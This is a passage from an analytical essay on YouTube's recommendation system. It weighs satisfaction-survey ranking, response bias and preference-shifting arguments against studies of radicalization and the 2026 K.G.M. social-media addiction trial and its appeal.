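Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by satisfaction. Of the twenty or so tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political camps than the engagement feed. That supports Goodrow's answer, since asking people what they wanted produced a different feed that was better in most respects.

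The improvement was lopsided, however. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced these attacks without showing people more of their own side. The simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts. But it does suggest that a feed can satisfy people partly by showing them less of what they disagree with.

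### Who answers, and what the survey asks

Users answered about 2% of the surveys that Google's researchers studied, which is enough to train a model on because the number of surveys is so large. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that people are more likely to respond when they are satisfied, which is a more serious problem than the low response rate.

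Suppose half of 10,000 surveyed viewers are satisfied, and satisfied viewers answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1%. YouTube would receive 150 answers from satisfied viewers and 50 from dissatisfied ones, so three quarters of viewers would seem satisfied. The held-back answers wouldn't reveal the error, because they also come from people who chose to answer.

As a remedy, the engineers predicted each viewer's chance of answering and gave more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts three times as much as one from someone with a 3% chance. In a live test, this reduced unsatisfying viewing overall. The reduction was largest among the groups least likely to answer, while the group most likely to answer had slightly more unsatisfying viewing than before.

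The correction works only for differences the model can detect. If two viewers look identical in the data and only the contented one fills in the survey, weighting can't recover the other one's opinion. The engineers also capped the weights to keep the estimates stable, which left some of the bias in place. The problem is still open. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) observes that most methods still fill the gaps with behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training.

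A predicted rating is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. A ranker that selects the videos with the highest predicted ratings will tend to pick ones that the model overrates. Goodrow can reasonably reply that YouTube can keep surveying people about the videos the new system recommends. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues did this, and people's actual survey answers improved.

But they considered those answers too sparse to be the main measure, so they used a second model to predict survey answers and combined its predictions with engagement. By that measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. They call the second model's scores "ground truth", although those scores are predictions too. The real and predicted answers moved in the same direction, which is reassuring, but two models that learn from similar surveys can make the same errors.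 *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a paper on ranking short videos, still treats the gap between satisfaction proxies and true satisfaction as unresolved.

The survey question is also a problem, because YouTube asks about a single video, while Goodrow's own example was of regretting an evening. Someone could watch twelve ten-minute videos after midnight, honestly give each of them four stars, and still wish they had gone to sleep. YouTube would record two hours of valued watch time. Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube asks people the next day, which may help, since a tired viewer might mark the videos down. But a viewer may reasonably give a good video a good rating and blame themselves for the late night. To measure the regret, YouTube would have to ask about the whole session.

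### Ratings from a changed viewer

Better surveys could fix much of this, but they would do less to address Russell's argument, because people whose preferences have shifted will answer based on their new ones.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, analyze the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual model of a recommender uses one fixed reward function to describe what a person wants. In their model, the system's actions can change the reward function. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob, who doesn't want it. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. If the system maximizes the sum of these scores and can show him the content at least three times, its best policy is to convert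 him.

Suppose Bob fills in YouTube's surveys. He gives the first video one star and the rest five. The model learns to predict his ratings, its predictions match the answers held back for testing, and his valued watch time goes up. The data contain no sign that anything has gone wrong. Retraining the model on newer answers might not help, because Bob would now ask for more videos like these.

The low first rating would stop a myopic system from ever showing Bob the video. But YouTube's ranker now adds up satisfaction over later watches, which is closer to an objective that rewards converting him. Wu and colleagues train it on viewers' behaviour over the past few days, so it could learn to exploit only fairly quick changes. A short horizon isn't always safer, either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the viewer's trust later,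 so optimizing over a longer horizon discourages it. They note that this was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons.

A defender of YouTube could also say that people's tastes ought to change. Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube had a profound and positive effect on his daughter's character, and that his team had worked for eight years on introducing viewers to things they might come to like. Someone who finds mathematics lectures dull at first and later loves them would produce the same pattern of ratings as Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that a different story with the same formal structure can make the influence seem desirable, so that structure alone may not determine which preferences should count.

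They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. A system that always serves a person's original preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown. Another objective requires that every version of the person, before and after any change, do at least as well with the system as without it. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. Since nobody has an objective that handles all these cases, it would be unfair to blame YouTube in particular for lacking one. But a five-star rating shows only that the recommendation suited the viewer who gave it, regardless of what shaped that viewer's preferences.

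Goodrow comes closest to answering Russell when he tells Fridman that the algorithm is "mostly just keeping track of what the viewers do" and reacting to it. He said that when people complain about the algorithm, the viewers may be responsible, and sometimes they surely are. But his description is hard to reconcile with his hope that recommendations will help people develop new interests. If recommendations can shape viewers' interests by design, they can presumably also shape them in directions nobody chose.

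### Overruling the viewer

Goodrow's essay says that YouTube does not want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though someone may be very satisfied by them. For news and information, human judgments of quality can overrule watch time, surveys and every other signal from viewers.

Human evaluators, including experts such as doctors for medical topics, assess videos and channels using published guidelines. They judge how authoritative a video is by the speaker's expertise and reputation and by whether the video delivers what it promises. They identify borderline content by considering whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Goodrow told Fridman that YouTube instructs evaluators to favour scientific consensus and sends the same item to several people to reduce individual bias. YouTube then trains a model on their decisions and uses it to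 score every video on the site. It promotes authoritative videos on news topics and demotes borderline ones.

When YouTube began demoting borderline content in 2019, US watch time from recommendations of such videos on channels the viewer didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The videos stayed on YouTube, and people could still watch the channels they subscribed to. Goodrow's stated goal was to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views on YouTube.

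Goodrow adds that borderline content isn't especially engaging. Flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round, and surveys find that only a very small portion of viewers are satisfied by borderline content. These are averages over all viewers, however, and a personalized recommender could do well by finding the few people who would watch flat-Earth videos for hours and rate them highly. The averages also come partly from a period when YouTube was limiting the reach of such videos.

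Human ratings guard against preference shifts better than surveys do, because an evaluator can mark down a conspiracy video even after Bob has been converted and gives it five stars. But YouTube must then decide what is accurate and harmful on behalf of people who may disagree, and must rely on another model to apply those decisions to billions of videos.

The evaluators judge videos and channels, though, and many of the changes a recommender might cause in a person don't involve bad videos. If someone gradually comes to want three hours of accurate, harmless and well-made videos every night, the evaluators will find nothing to demote.

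## What studies and a 2026 trial show about YouTube's effects

Researchers outside YouTube have mostly tested the political criticism that its recommendations lead people to extreme views. Some measure exposure, meaning what YouTube recommends. Others measure behaviour, such as what people watch or comment on, and a few measure attitudes. Russell's claim is about what people want, so evidence of exposure isn't enough to support it. But *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, finds more evidence of potentially polarizing exposure than of people's views becoming more polarized.

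YouTube began demoting borderline content in 2019, so later data can't show what the recommender did when watch time was the company's main goal.

### Viewing in the watch-time years

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues followed people through the comments they left, collecting more than 72 million on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Some channels belonged to large media companies. The researchers sorted the rest into the Intellectual Dark Web (academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects), the Alt-lite (right-wing activists who deny being white supremacists) and the Alt-right (the most extreme group, which embraces white supremacist ideas).

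The researchers then checked whether people who had commented only on the two milder groups later commented on Alt-right videos. Of the people who fitted that description in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video by 2018, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on the media channels. Around 40% of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups.

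These measurements cover behaviour from before the demotion and are the best evidence that part of YouTube's audience moved towards the extremes in the watch-time years. They don't show why. People might have followed links from other sites, or watched Alt-right videos for years before commenting on one.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected more than two million non-personalized recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a visitor who follows five in a row. A visitor who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed recommended channels came across an Alt-right channel about one time in 25. When the visitor followed recommended videos instead, the kind of recommendation Goodrow's team ranked by watch time, this happened about one time in 2,000. But YouTube began its demotion that same year, so the simulation may be poor evidence about earlier recommendations, and personalized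 ones could differ considerably.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used records of what people watched, whether or not they commented. The data cover the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of the data predate the demotion, but they include only the last year of the drive to a billion hours. Far-right channels rose from 0.17% of viewing time in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, while the group of people who mainly watched far-right political channels shrank slightly after the end of 2016. A smaller group would watch more if the recommender made committed viewers more committed, but also if casual viewers drifted away or the channels made more videos.

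Hosseinmardi and colleagues checked which page people had visited just before each far-right video. It was another YouTube video 36% of the time and a site outside YouTube 41% of the time. They count the YouTube homepage, at 8%, separately, but YouTube fills it with recommendations too. With the homepage included, recommendations could have prompted about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for left-leaning channels. Far-right channels therefore don't seem to have depended on the recommender more than others did.

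In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start than later on, the opposite of what we would expect if recommendations led people to the extremes step by step. A change in someone's tastes could easily take longer than one session, but the month-to-month data don't show a general drift to the right either. Most people watched the same kind of political channels from one month to the next, and someone who mostly watched centrist channels had about a 1% chance of mostly watching far-right ones the month after.

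People who mostly watched far-right YouTube channels were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that these viewers already preferred such content when they came to YouTube. However, *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) points out that YouTube's recommendations can draw on what Google's trackers record on news websites. People's viewing on YouTube could therefore resemble their browsing elsewhere partly because the recommender responds to both.

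In his 2021 essay, Goodrow interprets the research as showing that recommendations don't steer viewers towards extreme content, and that political viewing on YouTube reflects preferences people also show elsewhere online. His interpretation is close to Hosseinmardi and colleagues' conclusion but goes further than their data support. They found no evidence that recommendations systematically cause far-right viewing, but they say their results can't rule it out because they could not see which videos YouTube had recommended. Goodrow's interpretation also doesn't explain the movement of commenters.

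### Recommendations after the demotion

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 1,181 American adults who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the recommendations YouTube showed them and what they watched between July and December 2020, so the study covers only the period after the demotion.

The researchers used lists from experts to identify extremist channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Only 15% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type. People who had expressed hostility to women in a survey two years earlier also watched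 these channels much more than others did.

Critics often say that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole". Chen, Nyhan and colleagues defined this as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits.

For the 2020 system, this is strong evidence against the popular story. Still, 3% of American adults would be several million people, although following one recommendation is unlikely to make anyone an extremist. The definition also leaves out people who subscribed because of a recommendation years earlier. Participants took the 2018 survey before their viewing was recorded, but they may already have been using YouTube for years, and the researchers acknowledge that susceptible people may have become radicalized before 2019.

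A browsing record can't show what the same person would have watched without the recommender. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to imitate 125 real viewers, 93 of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top Up Next video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

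On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had. The researchers estimated a baseline gap of 0.029 for Up Next and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation of partisanship is 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90 videos.

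The design separates the recommender's influence from the person's choices better than the earlier studies do, but only from the moment the accounts diverge. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, and the people in them had already been exposed to YouTube's recommendations, perhaps for many years. If those recommendations had shaped someone's taste for partisan videos, that taste would look like the person's own in the results. The accounts also have no tastes of their own, so the study can measure exposure but not whether preferences change. The researchers limit their conclusions to the period after 2019.

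Other audits have found that YouTube steers users more strongly toward extreme content. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Haroon and colleagues that used 100,000 automated accounts. Haroon and colleagues argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although the recommendations became only slightly more extreme as an account followed more of them. Most of the evidence is American. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, notes that the US party system limits researchers there to a two-sided left-right scale.

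### Measuring opinions

Liu and colleagues randomly varied the recommendations people saw and then asked their opinions. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly picked the next one from four recommendations. Some people were shown two videos from each side, while others were shown three that took the same side as the video they had just watched. In a fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The four experiments ran between 2021 and 2024 and had 8,883 participants in total.

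Conservatives who received the slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Choosing at random from the slanted lists would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the results don't necessarily mean that anyone's tastes had changed.

Opinions barely changed on the researchers' scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most groups, the researchers could not detect any effect of the slant. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations shifted conservatives' opinions by 0.03 and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The sequences that grew more extreme had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones.

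Because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, their results are evidence about a more aggressive recommender of the kind critics feared before 2019. The weak point is that sessions were short, averaging 23 minutes. The first three experiments could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04 or more. If each session moved someone by 0.005 and the shifts added up, the experiments would miss the effect, but 40 sessions would move that person a fifth of the way along the scale. The shifts might instead fade within days. Liu and colleagues describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging YouTube's algorithm towards balanced news led people to watch more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

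Russell's argument is about changes in what people want to watch, which can help a recommender maximize viewing. Such a recommender could make someone want more videos about guns without changing the person's position on gun control, so measuring opinions about the minimum wage also doesn't quite test his argument.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, covered a longer period. They asked 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later whether they would support breaking the law or using violence for their beliefs on issues such as abortion and immigration. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with those of 286 people whose answers had changed by a more typical amount. The videos the first group watched contained 13% more grievance language and about 7% more angry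 language than those the second group watched.

Over the year, however, angry language fell by 31% in the first group's viewing and rose by 11% in the other group's. If escalating anger on YouTube had made people more extreme, one would expect the reverse. The study also has no record of recommendations, and it classified people by the larger of their changes on two issues, which would be positive on average even if their answers had only varied at random. The study measures both viewing and attitudes over a year, but it can't show that one caused the other, and all its data come from after the demotion.

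There is therefore fairly good evidence that YouTube's recommendations have not pushed large numbers of people towards political extremes since 2019. There is much less evidence for the watch-time years. None of these studies tested whether YouTube got people to watch more than they wanted to, which is closer to what a Los Angeles jury had to consider in 2026.

### Goodrow's testimony

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court filings as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had harmed her mental health. She sued Instagram's owner Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok, and Snap, and the last two settled. Her case was a bellwether, a test for other lawsuits like it. According to the Daily Journal's *Google tells jurors plaintiff not addicted to YouTube in bellwether trial*, the case rested on the novel theory that the platforms themselves are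 defective products.

Goodrow took the stand on 23 February. Mark Lanier, K.G.M.'s lawyer, questioned him about the goal of a billion hours a day and showed him company documents that made engagement a priority. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), Goodrow replied, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," and said the aim was to give people value. The next day, he told jurors that the recommendation engine is designed to limit endless scrolling, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube VP defends design at Calif. addiction trial; youth ad-revenue study probed*.

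This is at least partly right about YouTube in 2026. Its engineers have published work on a ranking system that aims at predicted satisfaction, although minutes watched still count toward that measure. The claim is much harder to accept for the system in K.G.M.'s childhood. She was six or seven when YouTube set the billion-hour goal and ten or eleven when the company reached it. Watch time was the company's main goal in those years, largely at Goodrow's urging. The system was maximizing time even if, as he could reply, YouTube pursued it because it thought time reflected value.

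Lanier also told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, so he profited from increasing engagement. That is a reason to treat his testimony with some caution, but it applies to any executive with shares and isn't evidence of how the recommender works.

The most quotable exhibit is a 2016 slide that lists an "Addictive" app as an aspiration. Lawyers and campaigners on the plaintiff's side, who naturally pick the most damaging pages, have publicized it. People who make apps and games often use the word as praise for something hard to put down, and one slide doesn't show that engineers built anything in response. It does show that somebody at YouTube was willing to write the word down as an aspiration, which is hard to reconcile with Goodrow's account of the company's aims. The 2013 slide that Rachel Lanier later presented to the Senate subcommittee is less striking but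 probably better evidence, because it links particular features to longer visits.

### Twenty-nine minutes a day

YouTube's lawyer, Luis Li, relied on K.G.M.'s viewing records when he told jurors that she had used YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years (Fortune, *Google lawyer on YouTube*, 2026). He added that she had said before the trial that she did not consider herself an addict at the time, and that neither her father nor her therapist saw her as one (Bloomberg Law, *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos*, 2026).

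Half an hour a day is not much, which seriously weakens the claim that YouTube had a strong hold on K.G.M. in those years. But a five-year average can conceal a year of much heavier use. Two hours a day in one year and about six minutes a day in the other four would give the same average. Li was also describing the most recent five years, when K.G.M. was about 15 to 20, whereas K.G.M. claimed to have become addicted as a child. K.G.M. could have stopped thinking of herself as addicted by the time she gave that testimony.

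Li also compared YouTube to on-demand entertainment, where people watch what they choose. The comparison is partly fair, since nobody has to click on a recommended video, but much of what people choose comes from YouTube's list of recommendations.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, including $1.8 million from YouTube. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. The verdict therefore counts against YouTube's product design, and the jury did not conclude from the figure of 29 minutes that YouTube was blameless.

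The verdict concerns one user, K.G.M., and political extremism was not at issue. A person who watches compulsively may want to stop, whereas the viewer in Russell's argument has come to want what the system offers. K.G.M.'s claim of addiction could involve either or both, and jurors could find that the design harmed her without deciding how her wants had changed. They also had no way to compare her with an otherwise identical person who had grown up with a different recommender.

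Both companies asked the judge to order a new trial or to overrule the jury with a judgment notwithstanding the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). She refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). By 15 July, YouTube had joined Meta in appealing (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).
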